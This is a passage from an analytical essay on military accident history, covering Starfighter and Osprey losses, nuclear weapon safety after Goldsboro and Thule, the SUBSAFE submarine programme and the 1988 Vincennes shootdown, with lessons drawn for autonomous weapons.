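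German forces flew 916 Starfighters of all versions between 1960 and 1987. The Deutsches Museum's *Cold war military aircraft* gives 269 crashes and 116 dead pilots. Peitzmeier, who compiles a register of individual aircraft, agrees on the deaths but counts 292 aircraft written off. Over about 1.98 million flight hours, that is 14 or 15 losses per 100,000 hours. Peitzmeier calls this rate normal by international standards. The rate is well above the US Air Force's overall rate at the time, but the US figure included transport aircraft, which tend to crash less often than single-engined fighters.

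The crashes became a political crisis in the mid-1960s. Twenty-six aircraft crashed in 1965 alone, as Time's *West Germany* reported, and the press called the Starfighter the "widowmaker". By mid-1966, 61 crashes had killed 35 pilots, according to a history published by Spangdahlem Air Base. The head of the air force, Werner Panitzki, had to resign after saying that the purchase was politically motivated. His successor, Johannes Steinhoff, a jet pilot in the Second World War, promptly grounded at least part of the fleet to fit new ejection seats.

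The ejection seats may have saved many lives. Up to mid-1966, 57 pilots died for every 100 crashes. Subtracting those early losses from the final totals gives 35 to 39 deaths per 100 crashes for the later years. Better training may also have helped, for instance by teaching pilots to eject sooner.

Some causes were technical. 916 Starfighter, a website on the German fleet, lists two engine explosions within a month in late 1964 and an aircraft that lost a wing flap at high speed. The Starfighter also had to land very fast, and at low level pilots had little time to correct a mistake. Other crashes had more to do with training and conditions. In October 1964 a pilot became disoriented after an instrument approach to Memmingen, hit some trees and died.

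Historic Wings (2012), a popular aviation history site, puts most of the blame on the German air force. It attributes the low losses in Norway (six Starfighters) and Spain (none) to excellent training and experienced personnel. The Norwegian record is weak evidence for this, because six losses in 56,000 flight hours is about 11 per 100,000, not far below the German rate, and with so few crashes the difference could easily be due to chance. Spain's fleet was also too small for its record to be conclusive.

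A better argument is that, according to Historic Wings, the German air force's previous fighter-bomber, the F-84, had crashed at about the same rate as the F-104 and for the same reasons, including maintenance mistakes and disorientation in bad weather. If so, the air force already had a safety problem when it adopted the F-104, which was harder to fly safely. The decision to use a fast interceptor for low-level attack in central European weather was also organisational, although its effects appeared as technical faults and pilot error.

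### The Osprey reviews of 2025

The V-22 Osprey takes off like a helicopter, then tilts its rotors forward to fly like an aeroplane. It is the only military aircraft of its kind in service, so its operators have had to find out for themselves much of what can go wrong. Twelve Class A mishaps between 2020 and 2024 destroyed four Ospreys and killed 20 people, according to the Southern Maryland Chronicle (2025). The four fatal crashes happened between March 2022 and November 2023, in Norway, California and Australia, and off Japan.

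Two of the mechanical problems were old. Since 2010, crews had experienced "hard clutch engagements", in which a slipping clutch suddenly grips again and jolts the drive system. Impurities in the metal had caused gearbox failures since 2006. After the crash off Japan, the services grounded the whole fleet for about three months.

On 12 December 2025, the Naval Air Systems Command (NAVAIR), which manages the Osprey, and the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, published reviews of the aircraft. GAO found 28 unresolved safety risks rated serious or medium. Their median age was about nine years, and 17 had been open for between six and fourteen years. Officials told GAO that fixes were expensive and slow to engineer, and that the three services flying the Osprey had fleets of different sizes and trouble agreeing on priorities.

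NAVAIR was just as critical of its own programme; it wrote in its review that people had often identified risks but "not actively worked [them] to closure", The Air Current reported. Passages quoted in Newsday state that the total risk had been growing since the Osprey entered service. NAVAIR nevertheless reaffirmed that the aircraft was airworthy under existing controls and made 32 recommendations, according to ASDNews' *NAVAIR Releases V-22 Comprehensive Review Findings* (2025).

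In *Putting the Osprey in the Dock*, the defence analyst Laird (2025) argues that the GAO report unfairly singles out the Osprey. He says its long-run mishap rate is near the middle for US military aircraft, and that the larger problem is poor funding, weaker training and overstretched maintenance, which are making several fleets less safe. But an average mishap rate is compatible with GAO's main finding that hazards stayed open for years after engineers had identified them and rated them under the formal system for accepting risk. That is much harder to excuse than the early jet losses, when crews often died from faults that nobody yet understood.

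### Recent mishap rates and deaths

Across all the US services, the Class A mishap rate rose from 1.30 per 100,000 flight hours in fiscal 2020 to 2.02 in the first ten months of fiscal 2024 (Particle News, *Pentagon Data Shows 55% Rise in Deadliest Military Flight Mishaps Since 2020*). Mishaps in those ten months killed 25 people and destroyed 14 aircraft, according to the same Pentagon figures (Toropin and Kessler, 2025, *Data shows a spike in military aircraft accidents in 2024*). The number of mishaps then fell from 54 in fiscal 2024 to 39 in 2025 (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *New Aviation Mishap Task Force to Examine 'Concerning' Rise in Incidents*).

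The improvement did not last. Gliha and Freeman (2026) reported in *Severe non-combat military aviation 'mishaps' up from 2025, data shows* that by late July 2026 the total for the fiscal year had already passed that of 2025. Walsh (2026) reported in *Navy Class A Aviation Mishaps Reach Decade High* that the Navy finished the year with 16 Class A aviation mishaps, its most since 2014. According to the Naval Safety Command, the Navy's rate on 25 August was 2.12, compared with an average of 1.31 over the previous ten years.

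The Navy's total is less alarming for aircrew than it looks, because 11 of the 16 mishaps involved crewed aircraft in flight, the same number as in 2025. The increase came from accidents on the ground, which rose from one to three, and from two drone mishaps, up from none. Eleven is still above the ten-year average of 8.2, but a single year can mislead when the numbers are this small. The Navy's crewed mishaps jumped from four in 2013 to 14 in 2014, and its safety chief declined to call that a trend.

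The services also exclude some losses from their accident counts. In April 2025 an F/A-18 fell off the carrier *Harry S. Truman* while the ship was turning to avoid a missile fired by Yemen's Houthi movement. The Navy counted it as a combat loss rather than an accident, according to Task & Purpose's *Navy and Marine aviation accidents doubled amid Red Sea fight*. When an American ship mistakenly shot down another F/A-18 from the same carrier, the Navy did count the loss as an accident, because the exemption for enemy action does not cover suspected friendly fire.

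Flying now accounts for only a small share of the Navy's accidental deaths, far less than motor vehicles. Of the Navy's 61 accidental deaths in fiscal 2025, 46 were in off-duty motor vehicle accidents, seven were in off-duty recreation and eight were on duty, according to Navy Times' *US Navy reported 61 accidental deaths in fiscal 2025*. Two of the eight were the crew of a jet that crashed in Washington state. The Marine Corps had 40 accidental deaths, 28 of them in off-duty vehicle accidents. These counts exclude combat, illness and suicide, so they can't be used to calculate what share of all military deaths accidents cause.

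### Were the early losses the price of learning?

One defense of the early losses is that some knowledge could come only from flying. In 1946 nobody knew that a fast jet needed backup hydraulics, automatic damping of unwanted movements, or controls with artificial resistance. Rubel describes a long process of trial and error in which each new jet corrected defects found in earlier ones. On this view, a navy that waited for a safe jet would have waited a long time and might have had to fight the Soviet Union without jets.

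Several conditions made this learning possible. Nearly nine in ten of the Army's wartime accidents at home killed nobody, so a pilot could usually describe what had happened. Crashes on land also left wreckage to examine. The amount of flying exposed rare faults quickly. Naval aviation flew about 16 million hours in 1945, so a fault that caused one accident per 100,000 hours would have caused about 160 that year. At the Navy's present level of roughly 750,000 hours a year, the same fault would cause seven or eight accidents, spread over many types of aircraft.

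Stable designs probably helped too, since crews and mechanics had years to learn a type's faults. But they were not essential, because the Air Force's rate fell from 44 to below 10 between 1947 and 1959, when new models were arriving very quickly. Much of what people learned about weather, fatigue, landing speeds and maintenance carried over from one aircraft to the next. Lessons about an autonomous weapon may carry over less well if its developers retrain the software.

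Losses are hardest to defend as necessary where preventing them required no new technology. Written procedures, thorough training on each type of aircraft and a properly staffed safety agency were all possible in 1946. The Navy adopted them years later, after thousands of accidents, and some aviators resisted because the reforms devalued skills they were proud of. Carrier landings made naval flying inherently more dangerous than the Air Force's, so culture does not explain the whole difference in losses between the services. But a substantial part of the Navy's losses looks tolerated rather than necessary. The Osprey's old faults also look tolerated, since engineers understood them but officials were slow to pay for the repair.

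Commanders may also have been too quick to regard accidents as part of the job. In 2004 the Air Force's safety chief, Kenneth Hess, said he had never seen a mishap that could not have been prevented. Perrow would have objected that almost any accident looks preventable once investigators know its cause. But Hess had a point about the Air Force of that period. Between 1993 and 2002, it lost 85 aircraft and 18 lives to failures of engines and other systems, and 127 aircraft and 244 lives to human error. Many of the fatal errors were familiar, such as flying a working aircraft into the ground.

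Most of the people who died in these accidents were aircrew, who were operators in Perrow's sense. They had training, some control over the aircraft and at least some idea of the danger. Naval aviators even took pride in the danger, and Rubel writes that they thought of themselves as both exceptionally skilled and expendable. Consent was still far from complete, since a student pilot in 1943 could not know how a new bomber would behave, and an Osprey's passengers have no control over its gearbox. Bystanders have sometimes died as well. In January 2025 an Army helicopter collided with an airliner over Washington, killing 67 people, most of them civilians on the airliner.

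## Nuclear weapons and submarines: accidents treated as intolerable

The US Navy and Marine Corps kept flying after losing 776 aircraft in 1954, but no government could have responded as calmly to an accidental nuclear explosion. In 1963 the Navy decided that it could no longer accept losing a submarine every few years. With both nuclear weapons and submarines, officials tried to prevent one kind of accident altogether instead of reducing its rate. They succeeded more clearly with submarines, partly because the task was easier.

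### Always and never

A nuclear arsenal deters an enemy only if its weapons will work whenever leaders order their use. But leaders also want no weapon to explode in a crash or fire, or without authorization. The political scientist Peter Feaver called this the "always/never" dilemma. The two demands conflict because any switch that prevents an accidental explosion can also fail and leave the weapon a dud. The Army resisted an extra safety switch on missile warheads in the late 1950s for this reason, according to *One in a Million, Given the Accident* by Weaver, an engineer at Sandia National Laboratories, which works on the safety of American nuclear weapons.

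At first, "never" was fairly easy to achieve because crews kept the nuclear core apart from the rest of the bomb until shortly before use, so a crash could not cause a nuclear explosion. In the late 1950s, the United States changed to "sealed-pit" weapons, which had the nuclear material inside and could be used immediately. After that, preventing a nuclear explosion in a crash depended on switches and sensors.

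Officials also tried to estimate how many accidental explosions the public would tolerate. One military study assumed that people would accept them about as often as major natural disasters such as earthquakes. It recommended a limit of 1 in 100,000 a year for hydrogen bombs and 1 in 125 a year for the less powerful atomic bombs. The limit for atomic bombs would have allowed a better than one-in-four chance of an accidental explosion over 40 years. An article for the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) traces this thinking to a 1955 Army report on "acceptable military risks". Sandia's analysts objected in 1957 that such comparisons neglected public reaction. They also thought that in wartime any rate that did not significantly hamper operations should be acceptable.

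In 1968 Carl Walske, the Pentagon official responsible for atomic energy matters, set the limits that still essentially apply. Before a weapon receives the signal that prepares it for use, the chance that faulty components will cause a nuclear explosion must not exceed:

- one in a billion over the weapon's lifetime, in normal storage and operation
- one in a million per accident, in abnormal conditions such as a crash or fire.

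The second limit assumes that the accident has already happened, so bomb designers cannot meet it by showing that crashes are rare. Under the general system safety standard, by contrast, a team can lower a risk rating that way. Walske's rule also settled a disagreement over units. Some agencies had been calculating the risk per weapon and others for the whole stockpile, some per year and others per lifetime.

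For an arsenal of 10,000 weapons that each last 20 years, the first limit is one chance in two million a year. The second allows more risk when accidents are common. At three accidents a year, roughly the rate of the 1950s, it would permit three chances in a million a year. But both limits cover only component failures. Sandia's analysts had already warned in 1957 that such figures gave an unrealistic picture, because human error was a bigger danger than random component faults.

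### Goldsboro and Thule

On 24 January 1961 a B-52 bomber carrying two Mark 39 hydrogen bombs broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina. The National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014) includes a Sandia report, written soon after the accident, that explains how close each bomb came to exploding. In January 1968 another B-52, carrying four hydrogen bombs, crashed on the sea ice near Thule air base in Greenland.

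| Weapon | Safeguards that failed | What prevented a nuclear explosion |
|---|---|---|
| Goldsboro, first bomb | The break-up pulled out the safety pins and started the arming sequence; the parachute opened | The arm/safe switch was on "safe" |
| Goldsboro, second bomb | The arming sequence began; the impact turned the switch to "armed" | The parachute did not open, so the timer never started the high-voltage battery; the impact also broke the switch's contacts |
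| Thule, four bombs | Fire and explosions destroyed the bombs and scattered radioactive material | The conventional explosives went off without setting off a nuclear reaction |

Parker Jones, a Sandia engineer who reviewed the Goldsboro accident in 1969, counted four safety mechanisms on the first bomb. Three had failed or operated as if in an attack. The fourth was a simple low-voltage switch, and inspectors had found that other bombs had flown with this switch in the armed position because of shorted wires or human error. Jones concluded that the Mark 39 "did not possess adequate safety for the airborne-alert role", as the Lincoln Daily News (2013) reported when his memo became public.

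The safeguards failed together because a bomb that falls out of a disintegrating aircraft moves much like one dropped on purpose, so the accident pulled the same pins and could satisfy the same sensors. Engineers call this a common-mode failure. The term usually means one flaw that makes many identical systems fail the same way, but it also covers different safeguards that share a weakness. The Air Force was already removing the lanyards that pulled the pins, but these two bombs still had them.

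The fire at Thule began when hot air from a heating vent ignited rubber cushions in the cabin, according to PS Audio's retelling of Eric Schlosser's history of nuclear accidents. The aircraft lost power, the crew bailed out, and one of them died. Clean-up teams removed 237,000 cubic feet of contaminated ice, snow, water and debris.

As a safeguard, Strategic Air Command, which ran the American bomber and missile force, kept a B-52 over Thule around the clock to watch the base's early-warning radar. If the radar went silent, the crew could report whether the Soviet Union had attacked it or something had broken. But if one of the bomber's nuclear weapons had exploded near the base, the blast could have destroyed both the radar and the aircraft, and headquarters might easily have concluded that war had begun. Wentworth reports that a friend who worked at Thule recalled the falling bomber narrowly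 missing a building that contained cables for the nuclear blast alarm.

The United States cancelled its airborne alert the next day, as the Union of Concerned Scientists notes in *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons*. The system safety standard gives priority to this type of remedy, which removes the hazard instead of adding another device. The cancellation came seven years after Goldsboro and two years after a B-52 collided with its tanker over Palomares, Spain, where the conventional explosives in two hydrogen bombs went off and contaminated the countryside. By then the accidents were harming relations with allies as well as endangering people.

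### Redesigning the bomb

Walske's limits did not include a method for meeting them, and a new safety department at Sandia found that nobody could prove whether existing weapons complied. The engineers began burning and crushing components to see what would happen. Melting circuit boards connected the wrong wires, and impacts forced switches shut. The engineers displayed the results in a "burned board room" to convince managers and visiting officials.

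Their solution relies on two kinds of part. A "strong link" is a mechanical switch that isolates the detonators from electrical power. It connects them only after receiving a complex pattern of signals that a crash or fire is extremely unlikely to produce. The weapon does not store this pattern and receives it only when a crew deliberately arms the weapon. A wrong pattern locks the switch permanently. A "weak link" is a component that the weapon needs to explode. It is designed to fail in heat before the strong link does, which leaves the weapon unable to explode.

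Two such subsystems that each fail once in a thousand accidents together meet the one-in-a-million requirement only if they fail independently. Weaver acknowledges that independence is harder to achieve in more complex designs.

The military was slow to adopt the new designs. In the mid-1970s, Sandia reviewers found that they could not show analytically how unsafe a weapon was under some accident conditions. According to the National Security Archive, senior officials decided that more studies and gradual improvement were enough, because no weapon had yet exploded by accident. In 1990 only half of the stockpile had the new safety features. An expert panel reported in *Nuclear weapon safety* that most weapons would need to be modified or retired, and that some still lacked the data for a credible safety analysis. It took more than forty years to reach the point where specialists at a 2012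 workshop were mostly unworried about the safety of American warheads.

### False warnings

Better switches could not stop a government that wrongly believed it was under attack from launching its weapons. *A Limit to Safety* (Borrie, 2014) applies Perrow's theory to the systems that put nuclear forces on alert and control their launch. These systems are complex because they combine information from many sensors and computers, and tightly coupled because leaders may have only minutes before missiles arrive.

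On 9 November 1979 the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) reported a Soviet missile attack. President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, was about to telephone the president when he learned that the alarm was false. Documents published by the National Security Archive attribute the false alarm to a test on an overworked computer system. Worn-out computer chips caused further false warnings in 1980. In 1983 the Soviet Oko warning system showed American missiles approaching. The officer on watch, Stanislav Petrov, judged that the system had malfunctioned and told his superiors so instead of reporting an attack.

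People caught each of these errors in time. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, worries that a future officer in Petrov's position might defer to the machine because of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output more than the evidence warrants. Developers would also have to train a warning system on simulated attacks, because there are hardly any real ones. Petrov's success is weak evidence that human supervision works in general, since an officer with a different temperament might have passed the warning on.

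### Sagan's test of the two theories

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Sagan used the American nuclear arsenal to test Perrow's theory against that of the high reliability researchers, first working out what each side would expect. *High reliability organizations* (2019) summarises the researchers' conditions for safety, including leaders who put safety first, backup systems, a strong safety culture, authority for people close to the danger, and learning from mistakes. If the researchers were right, an organisation with these features should have few dangerous failures, and its backups should stop any that occur.

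Sagan chose nuclear weapons as a hard test of Perrow's theory. Political leaders had every reason to prevent a nuclear accident, the military had generous funding, and its members were disciplined and largely isolated from civilian life. There had never been an accidental nuclear detonation. Sagan reasoned that if serious, unforeseen failures were common even under these conditions, they would probably be common in less favourable ones too.

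Classified records, many of them newly released, showed a series of near-accidents that outsiders had not known about. Several took place during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. A guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder, shot at it and raised the alarm. The wrong alarm sounded at an airfield in Wisconsin, and pilots ran to their aircraft believing that war had begun. An official drove onto the runway to stop them. Three days later, a radar station detected a satellite just as someone loaded a test tape simulating an attack from Cuba, and its operators mistakenly reported that a missile was heading for Florida.

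A bear, a miswired alarm and a fleet on high alert are the kind of combination Perrow had in mind. Each was manageable by itself, but a safety analyst would probably not have listed them together. Sagan argued that common sense and luck had prevented disaster as much as the safety systems had.

Sagan then asked why the organisations had not learned more from such events. *Limits of safety*, his conference abstract, partly attributes this to the members' own interests, which make them reluctant to look closely at failures. Secrecy made it easier to avoid doing so. When a Sandia physicist tried to collect accident data for a 1959 study, the armed services were reluctant to supply it, and the resulting report recommended that the Pentagon tell the nuclear weapons authorities about all accidents. Meanwhile, military spokesmen told the public that an accidental nuclear explosion was essentially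 impossible.

Blaming individuals also limited learning from accidents. In September 1980 a mechanic dropped a socket in a missile silo near Damascus, Arkansas. It fell about 70 feet and pierced the missile's fuel tank. The local commander wanted to open the silo and let the vapour out, but headquarters overruled him. Two airmen went in. One of them, David Livingston, switched on a fan, and the missile exploded, killing him and throwing its warhead 200 yards from the silo. *On the Brink*, Sagan's review of Schlosser's book in The American Scholar, says that the Air Force blamed Livingston for using the fan without orders, which his surviving colleague disputed. Investigators who stop at blaming the victim have less reason to examine the missile's design or the decision at headquarters.

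The third obstacle was redundancy, the engineers' usual remedy for failure. Sagan gave three reasons why adding backups can make a system less safe. The backups may share a hidden weakness, as at Goldsboro. People may take less care because they expect someone else to catch a mistake. And an organisation that feels safer may take bigger risks. In August 2007 crews at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota loaded six nuclear-armed cruise missiles onto a B-52 by mistake and flew them to Louisiana. Several people could have checked the missiles, but each assumed that another had done so. In *How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008), a computer simulation of a security force supported two of the three reasons, though a model of guards is only indirect evidence about nuclear weapons.

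### What a clean record can prove

The reliability side can reply that no weapon exploded. Rowan, in *A Perfect Record*, credits the technology, policies and procedures that people have refined over decades, but accepts that some risk will always remain. Even Goldsboro fits this reading, because the last switch worked. The Cuban crisis fits too, because American bombers flew about 20 million miles on airborne alert during and after it without a reported accident.

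The absence of an accidental nuclear explosion puts only a loose upper limit on the risk. Weaver counts roughly 35 nuclear weapon accidents and incidents between 1950 and 1960. Even if every one had exposed a complete, sealed-pit weapon to the danger of exploding, which many did not, this record would only show with 95 per cent confidence that the chance of a nuclear explosion per accident was below about 1 in 12. Confirming Walske's figure of one in a million by experience alone would take about three million accidents without a nuclear explosion. Eighty-one years without an accidental nuclear explosion are compatible with an annual risk of nearly 4 per cent. The record is even harder to interpret for accidental nuclear war, which might leave few people alive to record it.

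Near-accidents provide evidence that a count of explosions leaves out. Suppose a bomb has four safeguards, each of which independently fails in one accident out of a hundred. Three or more would fail together in about four accidents per million. Three failed at Goldsboro, which was among the first few dozen accidents, so either the safeguards were much weaker than assumed here or they were not independent. This supports Sagan's view of the weapons of 1961. It is much weaker evidence about modern weapons, whose designers tested their parts to destruction and knew about Goldsboro.

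In the closing pages, which Milan quotes in *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*, Sagan wrote that the military commands had been "asked to do the impossible" and had done better than anyone should have expected. But in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* he compared the superpowers' Cold War experience to a walk across thin ice, which does not prove that anyone else could cross safely.

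The study is less decisive as a test of the theories. Reliability researchers can count every error that someone caught as a success for the system, while Sagan counts many of them as failures that luck contained. Which reading is right depends on whether a similar error would be caught next time, which cannot be determined from the archives. Sagan's strongest evidence is that the nuclear commands often hid or misattributed their mistakes, since the reliability theory depends on organisations studying their mistakes and learning from them.

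### The loss of the *Thresher*

On 10 April 1963 the USS *Thresher*, the first of a new class of fast, deep-diving nuclear submarines, sank during a test dive off the coast of New England. All 129 people aboard died, 17 of them civilians. Nobody knows the exact cause. *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan* (2003) gave Congress the Navy's best reconstruction.

The submarine had about 3,000 brazed pipe joints exposed to the full pressure of the sea. During its last shipyard visit, workers tested 145 of them with a new ultrasonic method, on the condition that the tests not delay the ship. Fourteen per cent of these were substandard, which implies more than 400 bad joints in the whole submarine. One or more probably burst and flooded the engine room. Salt spray then short-circuited electrical equipment, the reactor shut down and the submarine lost propulsion. The crew tried to blow water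 out of the ballast tanks with compressed air, but moisture in the air probably froze and blocked the pipes.

The way these failures combined would fit Perrow's theory, but the bad joints were not a surprise in the same way. The shipyard had already found some of them, and the schedule had taken priority over testing the remaining joints. The Navy could therefore address the cause without foreseeing every possible combination of faults.

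### How SUBSAFE works

The Navy founded its Submarine Safety Program, SUBSAFE, within two months. NAVSEA, the command that designs and maintains the Navy's ships, says that the service had no real doctrine for submarine safety before then. The programme is deliberately narrow: it aims to keep water out of the submarine and to ensure that the submarine can surface if water gets in. Other programmes deal with fire, weapons and the reactor. For each submarine, engineers draw a boundary around the structures and parts that matter for this, and SUBSAFE's strict rules apply inside it.

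Everyone who works inside the boundary must sign for each weld, test and repair. Inspectors must also be able to trace parts, for example to the original composition of their material (Thresher Base). The Navy keeps these records for the submarine's whole life. If a record is missing, the part does not count as certified, even if the work was good. When workers open a certified system for repair, they must document with new signed records that they restored it to the same standard.

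Three separate offices share control. Program managers are responsible for cost and schedule, but only a technical authority can relax a technical requirement, and its engineers must assess the risk of any exception. A safety and quality office audits the submarines and the organisations that build and repair them. Before sea trials, the program manager presents the evidence to a senior official in front of the other two offices, and any of the three can stop the process until a problem is fixed. Under the general system safety standard, by contrast, a program manager can accept a medium risk without anyone else's agreement.

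The Navy also works to keep its staff aware of the danger. In annual training, staff hear a recording of a submarine's hull collapsing. Many designers and senior managers go to sea in the submarines during their trials, so their own safety depends on the quality of the welds.

### Before and after

Between 1915 and 1963 the Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat, or one every three years. At that rate it would have lost about 13 more in the 40 years before Sullivan's testimony. It lost one, the USS *Scorpion*, which sank in May 1968 with 99 men aboard.

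The Navy does not consider the loss of the *Scorpion* a failure of SUBSAFE, because the submarine was not certified and, Sullivan said, the evidence pointed to a cause that the programme would not have prevented. That is a reasonable defence of the technical standard, but the *Scorpion* was still sailing without certification five years after the *Thresher* sank, so its loss counts against any claim that the Navy had stopped accepting the risk in 1963.

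A fall from 13 expected losses to one is too large to be luck. But some of it may have causes other than the programme, since the earlier period included two world wars, primitive boats and hastily trained crews. A comparison with the 1950s, adjusted for the number of submarines at sea, would be fairer. Because the programme focuses on flooding, its record also provides little evidence about collisions or fires.

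SUBSAFE came close to the drift that Snook described in Iraq. In the mid-1980s, audits and a series of component failures led the Navy to review the whole programme. The reviewers found that past success had made people complacent and that they had begun to treat requirements as goals. The Navy had set up a more independent safety office in 1985 and tightened compliance before anyone died. This is better evidence for the reliability researchers' view than the low number of losses, because the Navy found its own decline through audits instead of through a disaster.

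### What an autonomous weapon would lack

SUBSAFE had the advantage of a clear physical goal that hardly conflicted with the submarine's purpose, since a flooded submarine cannot fight. The always/never dilemma is harsher for autonomous weapons. A nuclear weapon normally goes unused, so its designers can make it very hard to arm. But a weapon that defends a ship against missiles may have to fire within seconds, and each check added to protect friendly aircraft could let a missile through.

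After Goldsboro, engineers stopped relying on sensors to distinguish a real attack from an accident, and made the safest nuclear designs require a signal that only a person would send. An autonomous weapon gives up this safeguard by definition, because a person activates it but its sensor readings then determine when it attacks a particular target. If an ambulance resembles an armoured vehicle closely enough, the weapon may attack it, much as a bomb that cannot distinguish a crash from a deliberate drop may detonate in a crash. An enemy can also create such resemblances on purpose, whereas the failure of a submarine's weak joint at sea is an accident.

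Records would also help less, because a signed test form is good evidence about a weld, but a record of a model's training data is poor evidence of how the model will behave in new conditions. Each retraining would also call for a new certification, as cutting into a certified pipe does. In peacetime the Navy can keep a submarine in port until the paperwork is complete, but an army whose enemy changes its tactics every few weeks will be under pressure to send out new software before then. SUBSAFE has never faced that pressure in a major naval war, so nobody knows how well the Navy would follow its rules in one.

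The people who approve an autonomous weapon are also unlikely to share its risks the way submarine designers do on sea trials. A military could partly make up for this with independent certification, outside audits and a technical authority that the program manager cannot overrule, none of which depends on the technology.

Maas argues from nuclear history that many military uses of AI will remain prone to normal accidents, and that promises of "meaningful human control" are therefore largely inadequate. This may be right about a weapon's choice of targets, but the argument is weaker for simpler functions, such as a timer that disarms the weapon or a device that keeps it from firing outside a set area. Engineers could put a SUBSAFE-style boundary around these functions and test them separately from the software that recognises targets. These safeguards would limit how long and how far a faulty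 weapon could do harm, but they would not protect anyone inside the area while the weapon was active.

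## Aegis warships: the Vincennes in 1988 and the Gettysburg in 2024

The crew of a warship that may be under attack has only minutes to decide whether to fire on an aircraft it cannot identify. Crews of US Navy cruisers and destroyers make that decision with Aegis, a combat system that connects the ship's radar, computers and weapons. In July 1988 the cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. In December 2024 another Aegis cruiser, the *Gettysburg*, shot down an American fighter and narrowly missed a second.

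### What Aegis automates

Aegis detects aircraft, ships and missiles, tracks more than a hundred of them at once and matches weapons to targets. It exchanges this information with other ships by data link and displays it in the combat information centre, where the captain directs a battle. In 1988 it could not identify the type of aircraft it was tracking, and the *Vincennes*'s radar operators could not even judge an aircraft's size.

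Aegis crews can choose how much of the firing sequence to automate. At the lower settings, people decide which contacts to attack and authorise each launch, which makes Aegis a semi-autonomous weapon. At the highest setting, officers write rules in advance, for instance about the speed, height and direction of an incoming missile, and the ship fires at anything that fits them unless someone stops it. Aegis is then a supervised autonomous weapon. Navy crews generally keep this setting for attacks too fast for people to handle, while Army crews have operated the Patriot automatically more routinely.

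Launching a missile from the *Vincennes* took several people, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). The missile supervisor confirmed the order with the air warfare coordinator and pressed a button to authorise firing, and the captain turned a key. The ship also had two rapid-fire guns for last-moment defence. One was out of order, and the crew had set the other to automatic but blocked it from firing.

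### Seven minutes over the Strait of Hormuz

The US Navy was in the Persian Gulf to protect oil tankers during the war between Iran and Iraq. In May 1987 an Iraqi jet hit the American frigate *Stark* with two missiles, killing 37 sailors. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) recounts that the crew had watched the jet for an hour and the captain had decided not to fire. The Navy then revised its rules and stressed that captains did not have to wait for an attack before shooting. This made another *Stark* less likely, but it moved some of the danger from American crews to people in harmless aircraft that the crews might mistake for a threat.

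On the morning of 3 July 1988, Iranian gunboats fired on the *Vincennes*'s helicopter. The cruiser was fighting the boats when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai, 27 minutes late. The Iranian air force also used the airfield and had recently moved F-14 fighters there. The table combines data from the ship's tapes with the investigators' timeline.

| Minutes after detection | Distance (nautical miles) | Recorded altitude (feet) | Events on the *Vincennes* |
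|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47 | – | Radar detects the aircraft, which is sending a civilian code |
| 3 | 34 | 6,160 | An operator reports a military code and a possible F-14; one of the ship's guns jams |
| 4 | 29 | 7,000 | The ship tells its commander that it will fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turns away |
| 5 | 20 | 10,000 | The captain holds fire |
| 6 | 16 | 11,230 | Shortly afterwards, a crew member begins reporting that the aircraft is descending |
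| 7 | 10 | 12,950 | Two missiles leave the ship and hit the aircraft at 13,500 feet |

The captain, Will Rogers, learned of the possible threat about three minutes and 40 seconds before he decided to fire, and the gunboats took up most of his attention. After one gun jammed, the ship turned hard at 30 knots to bring the other to bear, which threw books and loose equipment off the desks. One officer jumped up and said the aircraft might be a commercial flight. Rogers raised a hand to show he had heard.

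The crew broadcast warnings on military and civilian distress frequencies. The airline pilot was probably too busy with the climb and air traffic control to be listening, and the wording did not make clear which aircraft the crew meant.

The crew had some reason to expect a fighter. Iranian fighters had flown during a naval battle in April. Over the previous month, American ships in the area had issued 150 challenges, 125 of them to Iranian military aircraft and only two to airliners. But ships challenge aircraft that already look suspicious, so these figures are a poor guide to what was likely to take off from Bandar Abbas. The investigators listed ten civilian flights scheduled from there that day, and eight F-14 patrols in the whole preceding week.

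### How the crew came to see an attacking fighter

The military code, which intelligence had linked to Iranian F-14s, probably came from an aircraft on the ground. When an operator selected the airliner at take-off, the identification equipment began checking for replies from the area around the airfield. Operators had to move that area by hand, and it stayed where it was for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew on. Layers of air near the sea were carrying radio signals unusually far that day, so the equipment could have picked up a parked military aircraft's reply, and the operator attributed it to the airliner. Aegis itself recorded only the civilian code.

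The reports of a descent are harder to explain, because the recorded altitude rose until the missiles hit. A petty officer called out falling altitudes on the internal voice circuit, eventually shouting. The officer advising Rogers on air defence had the correct figure on a console in front of him but did not check it. He testified that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people" whom he knew to be reliable.

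Navy doctors who advised the inquiry suggested "scenario fulfilment", in which people convinced that an attack is coming unconsciously distort the evidence to fit. The investigators also thought that the petty officer might have read out distances, which were falling, and that others mistook them for altitudes. Witnesses' memories were little help. One recalled an altitude of 7,800 feet, which was the height of the wreck 33 seconds after the missile struck.

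In *Machine Failing*, Ding puts more weight on the displays. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at RCA, which developed Aegis, had served on ships with similar equipment in the Vietnam War. In the mid-1970s he argued for an indicator showing how fast an aircraft was climbing or descending, and ended up screaming at his boss about it. The finished system had no such indicator, so during combat controllers had to compare altitude figures from different times in their heads or on paper. The large screens that Rogers and his senior officers watched could not show current altitude.

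Aegis may also have confused the crew by renumbering the airliner. The *Vincennes* first labelled it 4474. The computer then switched to 4131, the number the nearby frigate *Sides* had given the same aircraft, and 4474 was reassigned to an American jet landing on a carrier in the Gulf of Oman. According to a reconstruction by Captain Kristen Ann Dotterway, which Ding cites, crew members who asked about 4474 would have received figures for the jet, which really was descending.

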